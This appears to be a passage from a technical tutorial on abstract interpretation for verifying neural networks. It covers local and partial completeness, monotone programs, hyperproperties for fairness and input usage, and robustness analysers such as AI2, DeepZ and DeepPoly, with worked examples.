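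Boxes are locally complete for a single weighted sum at a closed, bounded set X exactly when X has points at the two corners of its bounding box where the sum is smallest and largest, ignoring inputs with weight zero. The sum is smallest where each input with a positive weight is at its lower end and each input with a negative weight is at its upper end, and it is largest at the opposite corner. For x + y on the unit square, these corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so boxes are locally complete at {(0, 0), (1, 1)} but not at {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. For x − y, the corners are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so boxes are not locally complete at {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

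Local completeness composes across layers, as long as one states it for the right sets. Let f♯ and g♯ be the best transformers of two consecutive layers f and g. Suppose that the domain is locally complete for f at X and for g at f(X). Then

f♯(α(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))) = α(f(X)), by local completeness of f at X, and

g♯(α(f(X))) = α(g(γ(α(f(X))))) = α(g(f(X))), by local completeness of g at f(X).

Substituting the first line into the second gives g♯(f♯(α(X))) = α(g(f(X))), so the layer-by-layer result is the tightest shape around the real outputs. The same argument works for any number of layers.

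The second condition concerns the values that actually reach g. Bruni and colleagues show why it is needed with a program on whole numbers that subtracts 2 from positive numbers and changes the sign of all others. Intervals are locally complete for this program at {2, 6}, which it sends to {0, 4}. They are not locally complete at {0, 4}, because the interval from 0 to 4 also contains 1, which the program sends to −1. Running the program twice on {2, 6} produces {0, 2}, but the analysis returns the interval from −1 to 2.

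### Two runs that stand for a whole region

Bruni and colleagues also prove that if a domain is locally complete for f at X, it is locally complete at every set between X and γ(α(X)). All these sets have the same abstraction, and their images under f lie between f(X) and f(γ(α(X))), which also have the same abstraction. Checking local completeness on a few well-chosen inputs can therefore establish it for a whole region.

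They turn this into a proof system that derives statements of the form [P] c [Q], where c is a program, P is a set of inputs, and Q is a set of outputs that c really produces from P. The domain must be locally complete for c at P, and Q must have the same abstraction as the full set of outputs. The rules check local completeness for each basic operation and pass the resulting set to the next. One rule lets the prover drop values from Q as long as Q's abstraction stays the same.

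For an example on the credit network, take the region from the first section, where amount and age both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Let P contain only the two applicants (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), whose box is the entire region. In the steps below, each layer includes its ReLUs, and the last layer computes margin = 1.16\*x21 + 0.07\*x22 − 0.90.

1. In the first layer, x11 is 0 throughout the region. The sum for x12 has two negative weights, so its extremes belong to the two applicants, at about 1.12 and 0.75.
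2. In the second layer, x21 and x22 both rise with x12. The two applicants give the points (1.36, 0.39) and (0.90, 0.12), which are opposite corners of the box around them.
3. In the last layer, both weights are positive, so the smallest and largest margins again belong to the two applicants, at about 0.16 and 0.70.

Each step is locally complete, so two runs of the network determine the exact range of the margin for infinitely many applicants. The lower end is positive, which proves that the network approves everyone in the region. If the bank had required a margin of at least 0.2, the analysis would have raised an alarm, and the applicant (0.6, 0.6) would have been a real counterexample.

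The local completeness checks give a reason, which ordinary testing lacks, to believe that other inputs behave like the few that were run. If a check fails, the domain is too coarse to separate true alarms from false ones step by step. In 2022 the same researchers showed how to refine a domain minimally so that the failing check succeeds.

### When no loss means no false alarm

Suppose that the output condition is a set S, and that the analyser accepts if f♯(α(X)) ⊑ α(S). If S is expressible and f♯ is sound and loses nothing at X, the analyser accepts exactly when the condition holds:

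f(X) ⊆ S ⇔ f♯(α(X)) ⊑ α(S).

Since nothing is lost, f♯(α(X)) = α(f(X)), and the rest is the earlier equivalence for exact properties, applied to the set f(X).

If the abstract domain cannot express S, false alarms can return even if no layer loses anything. This happens when the credit network outputs its two scores, because boxes cannot express "approve is at least deny". If a final layer outputs approve − deny instead, the condition becomes an interval, which a box can express. How the network computes the difference still matters, as three versions of its last step show for the same region.

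| Last step | Does any layer lose something? | Is the condition expressible? | Computed bounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output both scores and compare them | no | no | deny 0.72 to 0.94, approve 0.88 to 1.64 | false alarm |
| output both scores, then subtract in a separate layer | yes, the subtraction | yes | margin −0.06 to 0.92 | false alarm |
| compute the margin directly from x21 and x22 | no | yes | margin 0.15 to 0.71 | proof |

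Subtracting the scores in a separate step fails because both rise with x12, so the corner with the highest deny and the lowest approve never occurs. Computing the margin directly avoids that corner. This is always possible because two consecutive layers of weighted sums with no ReLU between them can be merged into one by multiplying out the weights. With more than two classes, the merged layer has one margin for each rival class, and "all margins are at least 0" is again a box. Merging doesn't guarantee completeness, however, because if the merged weights have different signs, the values that reach the layer may not include the corners it needs.

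### Measuring the loss

Most layers of a realistic network do lose something, and a small loss may be harmless. Marco Campion, Mila Dalla Preda and Roberto Giacobazzi introduced *partial completeness* in 2022 to make this precise. An analysis is partially complete at X, up to a bound ε, if

δ(α(f(X)), f♯(α(X))) ≤ ε,

where δ measures how far the computed shape is from the tightest one. In 2023 they and Urban generalised the choice of δ to *pre-metrics*. A pre-metric only has to give distance 0 from each element to itself, and it need not be symmetric.

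That freedom is useful because precision means different things in different domains. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the tightest interval contains only 0 and the analysis returns the interval from 0 to 10. Counting the extra whole numbers gives a loss of 10. This doesn't work for signs, because the sets are infinite, but one can instead count steps in the domain's ordering, so that going from "positive" to "non-zero" is a loss of one.

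For real intervals, a natural measure of the loss is how much longer the computed interval is than the true one. In the copying network, the true result is [0, 0] and the computed one is [−1, 1], so the loss is 2. If the input interval is split into k equal pieces, each piece gives [−1/k, 1/k], so the loss on each piece falls to 2/k.

An analysis that loses precision can still prove a property if the true margin is at least ε everywhere and the analysis adds at most ε to the interval's length, because the computed lower bound then cannot fall below 0. In the credit network, the smallest true margin is about 0.16, but the separate subtraction lowers the bound by about 0.2, which causes the false alarm. Halving both input ranges gives four smaller boxes, and the subtraction lowers the bound by only about 0.1 on each. The analysis then succeeds on all four boxes without merging the layers.

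Losses also pass from layer to layer. If the intervals for two units are each too wide by ε, a weighted sum of them can be too wide by (|w₁| + |w₂|)·ε, so large weights magnify early losses. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues bound this growth with a constant that limits how much output properties can change in proportion to a change in input properties.

### Monotone programs

One class of programs admits a complete analysis because of the functions they compute. A function is *non-decreasing* if raising its inputs never lowers an output, *non-increasing* if raising them never raises an output, and *monotone* if it is one or the other. Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis*, prove that a complete analysis of a program exists at an input set X under these hypotheses:

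- The domain is non-relational, meaning that it describes each variable separately, and it is at least as precise as intervals.
- X contains a least and a greatest element for the variables of interest, and the program terminates on them.
- The abstraction of the program's outputs on X has no holes in any of these variables.
- The program is monotone in these variables on the whole enlarged set γ(α(X)).

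The proof is short for boxes and a non-decreasing function f. Let m and M be the least and greatest elements of X. The box around X is the set of all x with m ≤ x ≤ M, and f(m) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(M) for each such x. The box around the outputs from this set therefore runs from f(m) to f(M). The box around f(X) is the same because m and M belong to X.

The function x + y is non-decreasing, but box analysis still loses precision on {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, which has no least element because (0, 0) is missing. Campion and colleagues give counterexamples for the other conditions too. For example, a sign analysis replaces the inputs (3, 4) and (4, 5) with all pairs of non-negative numbers. A program that returns 1 if x + y is at least 7 and −1 otherwise then appears able to return either value, although it returns 1 for both inputs.

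The theorem doesn't always hold for more detailed domains such as zones, which also bound the differences between pairs of variables. Zones can lose precision on a monotone program even if the input set has a least and a greatest element. The abstraction can add an impossible point, which the program then maps to an output that respects the order but violates a relation that the real outputs satisfy.

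Interval analysis loses nothing for ReLU on a bounded input set, because ReLU is non-decreasing. SiLU, a smooth activation function that dips below zero for negative inputs, is not monotone. Its values at −4 and 0 are about −0.07 and 0, but between those inputs it falls to about −0.28. If the input set contains only −4 and 0, an interval analysis still includes the points between them, so it raises a false alarm for the condition that the output is at least −0.1.

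The theorem guarantees completeness only for the best transformer of the whole program, not for an analysis that goes through a network layer by layer. The copying network computes the constant 0 and is therefore monotone, yet layer-by-layer box analysis of it returns [−1, 1].

The layer-by-layer analysis is complete if every layer is non-decreasing, as in a ReLU network without negative weights (biases may have any sign). Each layer then maps the least and greatest elements of its input set to the least and greatest elements of its output set, so every layer meets the hypotheses. Interval analysis of such a network is equivalent to running it on the lowest and highest corners of the input box, and its bounds on each score are exact.

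This precision limits what the network can compute, because ReLU and sums with non-negative weights preserve convexity as well as order, so each output is a convex, non-decreasing function of the inputs. Exact bounds on the scores also don't always determine the predicted class. If a network outputs the scores x and x + 0.1 for x in [0, 1], the second score is always higher, but the exact bounds [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap. Subtracting one score from the other within the last layer solves this case, but in general the subtraction introduces negative weights, and the margin may not be monotone even though both scores are.

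Comparing classes is much easier if the margin moves in only one direction as an input increases. Suppose that, for a fixed amount, a credit network's margin never rises with age. If the youngest and oldest applicants are both approved or both denied, everyone in between gets the same decision. Checking fairness at that amount then takes two runs, but a full proof still has to cover every amount.

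Monotonicity must also be proved, and this is undecidable for general programs. Campion and colleagues provide sound proof rules, though the rules can fail to find a proof for a program that is monotone. For an if-statement with a suitable linear test, both branches must be non-decreasing, and their results must respect the order at the boundary between them. ReLU satisfies both conditions because 0 and x are non-decreasing and agree at x = 0.

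Completeness also does not require monotonicity. For example, a program that sends 3 to 1 and leaves every other whole number unchanged is not monotone, since 3 gives a smaller output than 2. Intervals are still complete for it at {1, 5}, because the extra input 3 gives 1, which already lies in the interval from 1 to 5. Urban's *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* reports a generalisation in this direction in 2025, where conditions on what a program computes for a restricted set of representative inputs are enough to guarantee completeness.

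## Properties that compare executions, 2010 to 2018

Even an exact analysis of the outputs that a set of inputs can reach is not enough to decide fairness. Security researchers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to prove that a program's public output reveals nothing about its secret inputs. They called this requirement *noninterference*, meaning that any two runs that start with the same public inputs end with the same public output. If age is the secret input and the class is the public output, noninterference is dependency fairness.

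### Why agreement needs sets of sets

A Galois connection on sets of states cannot include an abstract value that means "all these states agree on x", although this is an obvious value to add when analysing noninterference. Its concretisation would be a set of states G, and the states in a set X would agree on x exactly when X ⊆ G. A single state always agrees with itself, so G would have to contain every state. But then every X would be a subset of G, including sets whose states disagree on x.

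One way around this is *self-composition*, which runs a program followed by a copy of it with all variables renamed. For the credit network, both copies receive the same amount but possibly different ages, and the property to prove is that they output the same class. This is an ordinary trace property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider generalise self-composition to *k-safety* hyperproperties, where at most k runs are enough to show any violation. They prove that each of these is equivalent to a trace property of k copies running side by side.

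The copies make the program larger. Two copies of the credit network have eight ReLUs in total, and so up to 256 paths instead of 16. Some hyperproperties also cannot be checked with any fixed number of copies. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system splits secrets into shares and must never, over all its runs, output every share of any secret. If each run outputs one share, exposing a secret with k shares takes k runs, and a secret can have any number of shares.

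Assaf and colleagues keep a single copy of the program and work with sets of sets instead. "Agree on x" represents the collection of all sets of states that agree on x, which does fit into a Galois connection. The analysis computes an abstract value a such that the program's set of runs is a *member* of γ(a), so the program has the hyperproperty H if γ(a) ⊆ H. They derive one rule for each kind of statement. The rule for an if-statement takes each set in the collection separately, sends each run through the branch its test selects, and combines the results into one set.

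The analysis derived from these rules lists the variables whose values don't depend on the secrets. After an assignment, the assigned variable is on the list only if every variable in the expression was on the list before. After an if-statement whose test depends on a secret, the analysis removes every variable that either branch modifies.

This analysis is of little use for neural networks. In the credit network, x11 and x12 both have a non-zero weight on age, so both come off the list in the first layer, and everything computed from them comes off too. The analysis therefore can't certify fairness even at an amount of 0.5, where age makes no difference. Since training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, a useful fairness analysis has to reason about the values that units take as well as which units feed into which.

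Assaf and colleagues also derive an analysis that bounds how many final values a variable can have once the public inputs are fixed. For the assignment l = (h mod 2) + l, where h is secret, l has two possible final values for each of its starting values. Dependency fairness is the case where this bound is one, so the classifier can output only one class once the non-sensitive inputs are fixed.

*Hyperhierarchy of Semantics* (Mastroeni and Pasqua, 2017) lifted Cousot's whole hierarchy of semantics to sets of sets. Abstraction still connects the old and new levels.

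### Subset-closed hyperproperties

A hyperproperty H is *subset-closed* if, whenever a set of runs T has it, every subset of T has it too. All trace properties are subset-closed, and so is dependency fairness, but the limit on mean response time over all runs is not.

Clarkson and Schneider came to this class through *refinement*, in which a programmer makes a loosely specified program more definite and thereby removes some of its possible runs. Refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. To show how it can break others, they describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies "the possible outputs are independent of the secret". One refinement always outputs the secret, which violates that property.

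Verification has the same problem, because the real set of runs lies inside the set that an analyser computes. If H is subset-closed and the computed set satisfies H, then so does the program. If H is not subset-closed, this conclusion does not follow. *Generalized noninterference*, for example, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. *Verifying Hyperliveness* explains that any set of runs that violates this property can be made to satisfy it by adding a suitable run for each offending pair. A coarse enough over-approximation would therefore satisfy the property for every program, even one that violates it.

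Clarkson and Schneider prove that all k-safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. *Verifying Bounded Subset-Closed Hyperproperties* (Mastroeni and Pasqua, 2018) focuses on subset-closed hyperproperties whose violations involve a bounded number of runs. These include noninterference and are easier to verify than hyperproperties in general.

### When a program uses an input

Data analysis raises a similar question. A widely cited 2010 economics paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt", contained a programming error that left out some of the data. The program still gave a plausible result, so there was no sign of the mistake. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) aims to detect such errors automatically, which requires defining what it means for an input to be unused.

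Their definition says that an input is unused if every outcome that is possible with one value of it is also possible with every other value. For a set of runs T and an input i:

unused_i(T) ⇔ for every t in T and every value v ≠ t₀(i), there is a t′ in T such that

- t′₀(i) = v, and t′₀ agrees with t₀ on all other inputs;
- t′_ω = t_ω.

The run t supplies an outcome that the program can produce, together with the inputs that led to it. The value v is an alternative value for i. The run t′ is the evidence that the outcome remains possible after the change. The outcome t_ω is the result of the run, or the symbol ⊥ if the run never ends. (The published formula compares entire final states, but the examples compare only the output variables. The narrower comparison must be the intended one, since a final state that still contained i would differ whenever i did.)

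This definition uses "there is" to handle non-determinism. Suppose a school admits applicants by drawing lots, and the input records whether an applicant is local. A local applicant may win while a non-local one loses, so the requirement that any two runs agree on the outcome fails, although the program never reads the input. Under Urban and Müller's definition the input is unused, because either kind of applicant can win or lose. The definition depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the input would still count as unused if the draw gave locals a 90% chance and everyone else 10%.

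Non-termination gives another reason. Take a program that checks whether a student has passed:

```
passing = True
while not english: english = False
```

If english is false, the loop never ends. Every run that finishes returns True, so comparing only finished runs finds no disagreement. But the program does use english, and it counts as doing so under the definition because no run with english false returns True. Treating ⊥ as an outcome also matters when a program is non-deterministic. Suppose it always returns "admitted" for locals, while for others it either returns "admitted" or runs forever. Each finished run has a counterpart in the other group, but the endless run for a non-local applicant does not.

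Urban and Müller's property is not subset-closed, and two lotteries show the consequence. Label the possible runs as follows:

| Run | Applicant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | local | admitted |
| B | not local | admitted |
| C | not local | rejected |
| D | local | rejected |

The fair lottery has all four runs and does not use its input. A second program admits every local applicant and draws lots only for the others, so its runs are A, B and C. It uses its input, since only non-local applicants can be rejected. If an analyser over-approximates these three runs by adding D, it obtains the runs of the fair lottery, and a test on that set would certify a program that favours locals. This can happen with any program, because the set in which every input can lead to every outcome always passes the test.

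### Sorting the runs by outcome

Urban and Müller solve this problem by moving to sets of sets, in two steps. The *outcome abstraction* sorts the runs into blocks with the same outcome:

α(T) = { {t ∈ T | t_ω = o} | o is a possible result or ⊥ }.

For the lottery that favours locals, the blocks are {A, B} for admission, {C} for rejection and the empty set for endless runs. The definition requires t′ to have the same outcome as t, so t′ always lies in the same block as t. An input i is therefore unused in T exactly when it is unused in each block. It is unused in a block if the block's starting states combine every value of i with each setting of the other inputs that occurs there. In the example, {A, B} meets this condition but {C} does not.

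The *dependency abstraction* then reduces each run to the pair (t₀, t_ω), as in Cousot's relational semantics. The pair is enough because the definition of an unused input does not mention intermediate states. Both abstractions are exact for this property, so a program leaves an input unused if and only if its dependency semantics passes the test. The 2020 fairness derivation starts with the same two abstractions.

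Over-approximation becomes sound again because it now adds sets to the collection and leaves the real blocks unchanged. For the lottery that favours locals, any over-approximation contains {C}, which fails the test, so no analysis of this kind can declare the input unused. Replacing {C} with {C, D} would not be an over-approximation, because it would remove the block {C}.

An analyser that works at this level needs abstract values that represent collections of sets of runs. Urban and Müller, for example, take a set S of variables that the program may use, which represents all the sets of runs in which every variable outside S is unused. A larger S is a weaker claim, so the analyser can safely include unused variables in S but must not leave out a used one.

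### Older analyses as special cases

Several existing analyses turn out to be abstractions of the dependency semantics. Urban and Müller compare them on a program that should check whether a student has passed three subjects, with a possible bonus for mathematics and science:

```
passing = True
if not english: english = False    # should set passing
if not math: passing = bonus
if not math: passing = bonus       # should test science
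```

Because of the two mistakes, the program uses neither english nor science.

| Analysis | Result on this program | Programs that may not terminate |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, with all inputs secret | some input may be used, without saying which | unsound |
| Strongly live variables | science is unused; english may be used | sound |
| Data usage, similar to program slicing | english and science are unused | unsound unless extended |

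The noninterference analysis is a simplified version of the one by Assaf and colleagues. One could run it once for each input, with only that input secret, but Urban and Müller consider this too cumbersome for programs that read large amounts of data. The analysis is also unsound for programs that may not terminate. For instance, the loop example above never modifies passing, so the analysis wrongly concludes that passing doesn't depend on english.

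Compilers use live-variable analysis to find values that a program will not need again. It works backwards from the output and treats every variable in a condition as needed. It therefore reports `english` as needed, even though the test on `english` controls an assignment that has no effect on the result. Treating these variables as needed also keeps the analysis sound for loops, because a loop's condition decides whether the program ends.

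Urban and Müller's own analysis resembles those behind *program slicing*, which extracts the parts of a program that affect a chosen result. Like live-variable analysis, it works backwards, but it counts a condition as used only if the statements under it use or change something that matters. To do so, it records for each variable whether the program uses it at the current level of nesting, uses it only at another level, overwrites it, or does not use it. Treating all loop conditions as used, or running a separate termination analysis, makes it sound for non-terminating programs.

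They also combined this analysis with a way of dividing arrays into segments and implemented it for a subset of Python in a tool called Lyra. On a program that counts failed exams but starts its loop at index 1 instead of 0, the analysis finds that the program ignores the first grade. Later work extended the framework to quantitative input use and to leakage between training and test data.

### What changes for a deterministic network

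A trained classifier is deterministic and always terminates. Urban notes that in this case the definition reduces to the simpler *agreement form*, in which any two runs that agree on all inputs except i have the same outcome.

The proof assumes only that T contains exactly one run for each combination of input values. Suppose i is unused, and take two runs t and s that differ only in i. By the definition, some run t′ has the same inputs as s and the same outcome as t. The program has only one run for those inputs, so t′ is s, and s and t have the same outcome. Conversely, suppose the agreement form holds, and take a run t and another value v. The program has a run with i = v and the other inputs unchanged, and by the agreement form this run has the same outcome as t.

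The agreement form is subset-closed, because any two runs in a subset of T are also in T. An analyser can therefore add impossible runs to a network's behaviour, test the agreement form on the enlarged set, and trust a positive answer. Runs A to D show how this differs from testing the original definition on a set of runs.

| Program | Finished runs | Unused? | Do any two runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
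| draws lots for everyone | A, B, C, D | yes | no |
| admits locals, draws lots for the others | A, B, C | no | no |
| admits everyone | A, B | yes | yes |
| admits only locals | A, C | no | no |
| admits non-locals, never ends for locals | B | no | yes |

The answer to "unused?" changes from yes to no and back to yes as the set shrinks from four runs to three and then to two. Agreement fails for runs A, B and C, so it also fails for every set that contains them, and adding D can't produce a false proof. It holds for A and B, and still holds for B alone.

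Only two programs, the one that admits everyone and the one that admits only locals, have exactly one finished run per input, and for them the two tests give the same answer. In the last row, the tests agree only because the table leaves out the endless run. This is why termination is required when an analysis records only finished runs. The reduction does not apply to a model that samples its answer at random, because that model is not deterministic.

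Applying the agreement form to fairness requires deciding which inputs may change together. Urban and Müller's definition changes one input at a time, whereas dependency fairness lets all sensitive inputs change together. The two are equivalent if every combination of values is a legitimate input, because the inputs can then be changed one after another and no single change affects the outcome. But suppose that three inputs encode a category as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). No two of these differ in just one position, so the three inputs have to change as a group. Testing agreement for each input separately would compare no pairs, and a biased network would pass.

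All runs in a block have the same outcome, so the agreement form is true of every block, whatever the network does. A test that uses this form must therefore compare different blocks to find an approved applicant and a denied one who differ only in age. Adding impossible runs to the blocks may create such a pair, which would be a false alarm, but it can't remove a real pair.

### Logics for general hyperproperties

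For hyperproperties that are not subset-closed, researchers have developed Hoare-style logics for proving that a program takes one hyperproperty to another. Cousot and Wang derive such logics by abstract interpretation.

*The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives a single logic that covers Hoare logic, its counterpart for proving that errors really occur, and an existing Hoare logic for hyperproperties. The main difficulty is that Hoare logic's rule for reasoning by cases can fail with abstract values. The rule says that if a program takes P₁ to Q₁ and P₂ to Q₂, it takes "P₁ or P₂" to "Q₁ or Q₂". For example, squaring a negative or a positive number gives a positive number. In a domain of signs that has no value for "non-zero", the smallest value that covers both cases is "any number", so the rule would conclude that every square is positive,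 which is false for 0. The logic therefore allows the rule only when the combined case includes nothing outside the separate cases.

The same rule is essential for hyperproperties. For example, a program that either leaves x alone or changes its sign ends with the set of values {1, −1} if it starts from {1}, and with {2, −2} if it starts from {2}. Either way, all its runs agree on the absolute value of x. If the two branches are analysed separately for both starting sets at once, one branch gives {1} or {2}, and the other gives {−1} or {−2}. Combining every result of one branch with every result of the other also produces {1, −2}, in which the runs disagree. To avoid this, a proof has to treat the starting sets {1} and {2} as separate cases and join the conclusions afterwards. Baldan and colleagues show that the guarded rule makes their logic complete for hyperproperties, meaning that every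 true statement has a proof if the language of assertions is expressive enough.

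## Reachable outputs and local robustness, 2018 to 2026

Local robustness within a distance ε of an input x is a trace property, R, so an analysis can start from the set of traces ⟦M⟧ itself, without sets of sets. Let B be the set of inputs within ε of x, and let t_ω stand for the output values of a run, without the hidden values. The abstraction keeps only the outputs of runs that start in B:

α(T) = { t_ω | t ∈ T and t₀ ∈ B }, γ(Y) = { t | if t₀ ∈ B, then t_ω ∈ Y }.

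The statements α(T) ⊆ Y and T ⊆ γ(Y) both mean that every run in T that starts in B ends in Y, so the two maps form a Galois connection. Let C be the set of outputs with the same class as x. Then R = γ(C), and the defining condition gives

⟦M⟧ ⊆ R ⇔ α(⟦M⟧) ⊆ C.

The set α(⟦M⟧) contains the outputs that the network can reach from B. We can decide robustness by comparing this set with C, so the abstraction is exact for R even though it drops the hidden values, the runs that start outside B, and which input produced each output.

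Computing the reachable outputs is the hard part. "Distance" usually means the largest change in any one input, so B is a box. A weighted sum turns the box into a slanted shape, and each ReLU can fold that shape, so the exact set may consist of exponentially many pieces. Analysers therefore enclose the set in a simpler shape after each layer. Apart from rounding, every false alarm comes from the extra points these shapes include.

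### AI2: boxes, zonotopes and sets of them

According to Urban and Miné's *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), AI2 was the first analyser of this kind for neural networks. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) observe in *AI2* that the common layers consist of linear maps and choices between cases. A ReLU has two cases. Max pooling, which reduces a block of values to the largest, has one case for each value that could be the largest. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over an image, which is a linear map with many zero weights. To carry a shape through a choice, AI2 intersects it with the condition of each case, applies that case's linear map, and encloses the results in a new shape.

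AI2 can do this with boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra. A *zonotope* is a set of the form

{ c + e₁g₁ + … + e_k g_k | each eᵢ lies between −1 and 1 },

where c is a point and the gᵢ are vectors. Two units whose values depend on the same eᵢ stay linked, so a weighted sum of a zonotope loses nothing. A polyhedron is any set that finitely many linear inequalities describe. Polyhedra are the most precise of these shapes, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially.

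A small network shows the differences. Its hidden layer comes from an example in the DeepPoly paper discussed below, and its output layer is new:

```
x3 = x1 + x2
x4 = x1 - x2
x5 = max(0, x3)
x6 = max(0, x4)

first  = 3.5
second = x5 + x6
```

The inputs x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, and the property is that the network always outputs the first class. This holds because x5 + x6 never exceeds 2. If both sums are positive, x5 + x6 equals 2·x1, and otherwise at most one of the two terms is non-zero.

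Boxes give x3 and x4 the range −2 to 2, and x5 and x6 the range 0 to 2. The upper bound on x5 + x6 is then 4, which exceeds 3.5 and causes a false alarm.

For zonotopes, write x1 = e₁ and x2 = e₂, so that x3 = e₁ + e₂ and x4 = e₁ − e₂. The ReLU needs an enclosing zonotope. In 2018 Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, which replaces AI2's general case rule with formulas made for each activation function. If the input x of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, DeepZ places the output between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Here the lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 1, and a new variable records the position between them:

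x5 = 0.5·x3 + 0.5 + 0.5·e₃, x6 = 0.5·x4 + 0.5 + 0.5·e₄.

Adding the two gives e₁ + 1 + 0.5·e₃ + 0.5·e₄, because e₂ cancels. The sum therefore lies between −1 and 3, which proves the property. Boxes give a tighter lower bound, 0, so neither domain is always better.

AI2 can also keep several shapes, up to a chosen limit. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), the pairs (a, b) form two line segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and from the origin to (0, 1). Any convex shape that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input reaches. If the rest of the network computes |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5|, its true minimum is 0.5, but its value at (0.5, 0.5) is 0. Two zonotopes, one for each segment, exclude that point and give the exact minimum. The limit matters because each further ReLU can double the number of shapes.

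Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks, including convolutional networks with up to 53,000 units, which earlier sound analysers could not handle. In one example, an attacker may brighten any of 84 pixels in an image of the digit 8. With 64-bit numbers this allows more than 10^1154 images, but a single zonotope describes them all exactly, and AI2 proved in one pass that the network classifies every one as an 8. The review reports that AI2 took less than 10 seconds on average to verify fully connected networks with up to 18,000 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the largest networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, AI2's more expressive shapes had a smaller advantage over intervals. The same year, DeepZ verified robustness in 97% of cases at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average.

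### DeepPoly: one lower and one upper line

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly, whose shapes lie between boxes and general polyhedra. For each unit, DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier units, together with a numerical range. Weighted sums are exact, because both bounds equal the sum itself. A ReLU is also exact if its input cannot change sign. If the input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU is *unstable*, and DeepPoly bounds its output y by

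λ·x ≤ y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), with λ = 0 or λ = 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph lies below it because ReLU is convex. Any λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, so λ = 1 when u > −l and λ = 0 otherwise.

To find a unit's numerical range, DeepPoly replaces each earlier unit with its linear bound, then does the same for the units in that bound, until only inputs remain. This is *back-substitution*. For an upper bound, a unit with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a unit with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. In the small network, both ReLUs satisfy 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 1, so

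x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Stopping one step earlier and using only the ranges of x5 and x6 would give 4 again. The last step changes the result because it accounts for the link between x3 and x4, which both contain x1 and x2.

| Shapes | Bounds on x5 + x6 | Margin of the first class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 to 4 | −0.5 to 3.5 | false alarm |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | −1 to 3 | 0.5 to 4.5 | proof |
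| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 3.5 | proof |
| Polyhedra | 0 to 2 | 1.5 to 3.5 | proof, with exact bounds |

The paper's own network has two more layers. The computed ranges of its two scores, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, so they don't prove the property. Back-substituting the difference of the scores gives a range of 1 to 4, which does. Back-substitution thus has the same benefit as merging the final subtraction into the last layer.

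DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per unit because a sum of p units with two lower lines each could have 2^p lower lines. With one line per unit, computing a unit's range takes time proportional to n²·L, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers, and the units in a layer can be processed in parallel. According to the review, a later version was up to 170 times faster and handled CIFAR-10 networks with up to 967,000 units.

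DeepPoly was also the first system to prove robustness to image rotations. A single shape around all the rotated images is too coarse, so the analysis divides the range of angles into small intervals, proves the property on each, and combines the results.

### Soundness without a best abstraction

Every bounded set has a smallest box around it, so boxes always give a best abstraction. Zonotopes do not always give one, as the small network shows. Its reachable pairs (x5, x6) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two zonotopes that contain this triangle are the square with 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 2, and the parallelogram with 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x5 + x6 ≤ 2. A smallest zonotope would have to lie inside both, and their intersection is the triangle itself. The triangle lacks the central symmetry that every zonotope has, so no smallest zonotope exists.

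A disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because cutting a corner off any polygon around it gives a smaller one. From a box of inputs, a ReLU network reaches finitely many flat-sided pieces, which do have a smallest enclosing convex polyhedron, but its description can be too large to use. With smooth activation functions or round input regions, a smallest polyhedron may again not exist. DeepPoly has no best shape even for one unstable ReLU, because it keeps only one of the lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and neither implies the other.

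Without best abstractions there is no map α, and so no Galois connection. Analysers with such domains keep only γ, which sends each abstract value z to the set of points it stands for, and require of each layer F and its transformer F♯ that

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F♯(z)) for every z.

This condition is enough for soundness, and it carries over from layer to layer. If G follows F, then G(F(γ(z))) ⊆ G(γ(F♯(z))) ⊆ γ(G♯(F♯(z))). The proof that DeepPoly is sound uses exactly this condition. The analysis doesn't need α to get started either, because the input box is itself a zonotope and a DeepPoly shape.

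Without α, a designer can't calculate the best transformer from the formula α∘F∘γ. The designer has to propose a transformer, prove it sound, and choose between incomparable candidates using a measure such as area. The equation that defines completeness for an operation also contains α, so it no longer applies as it stands.

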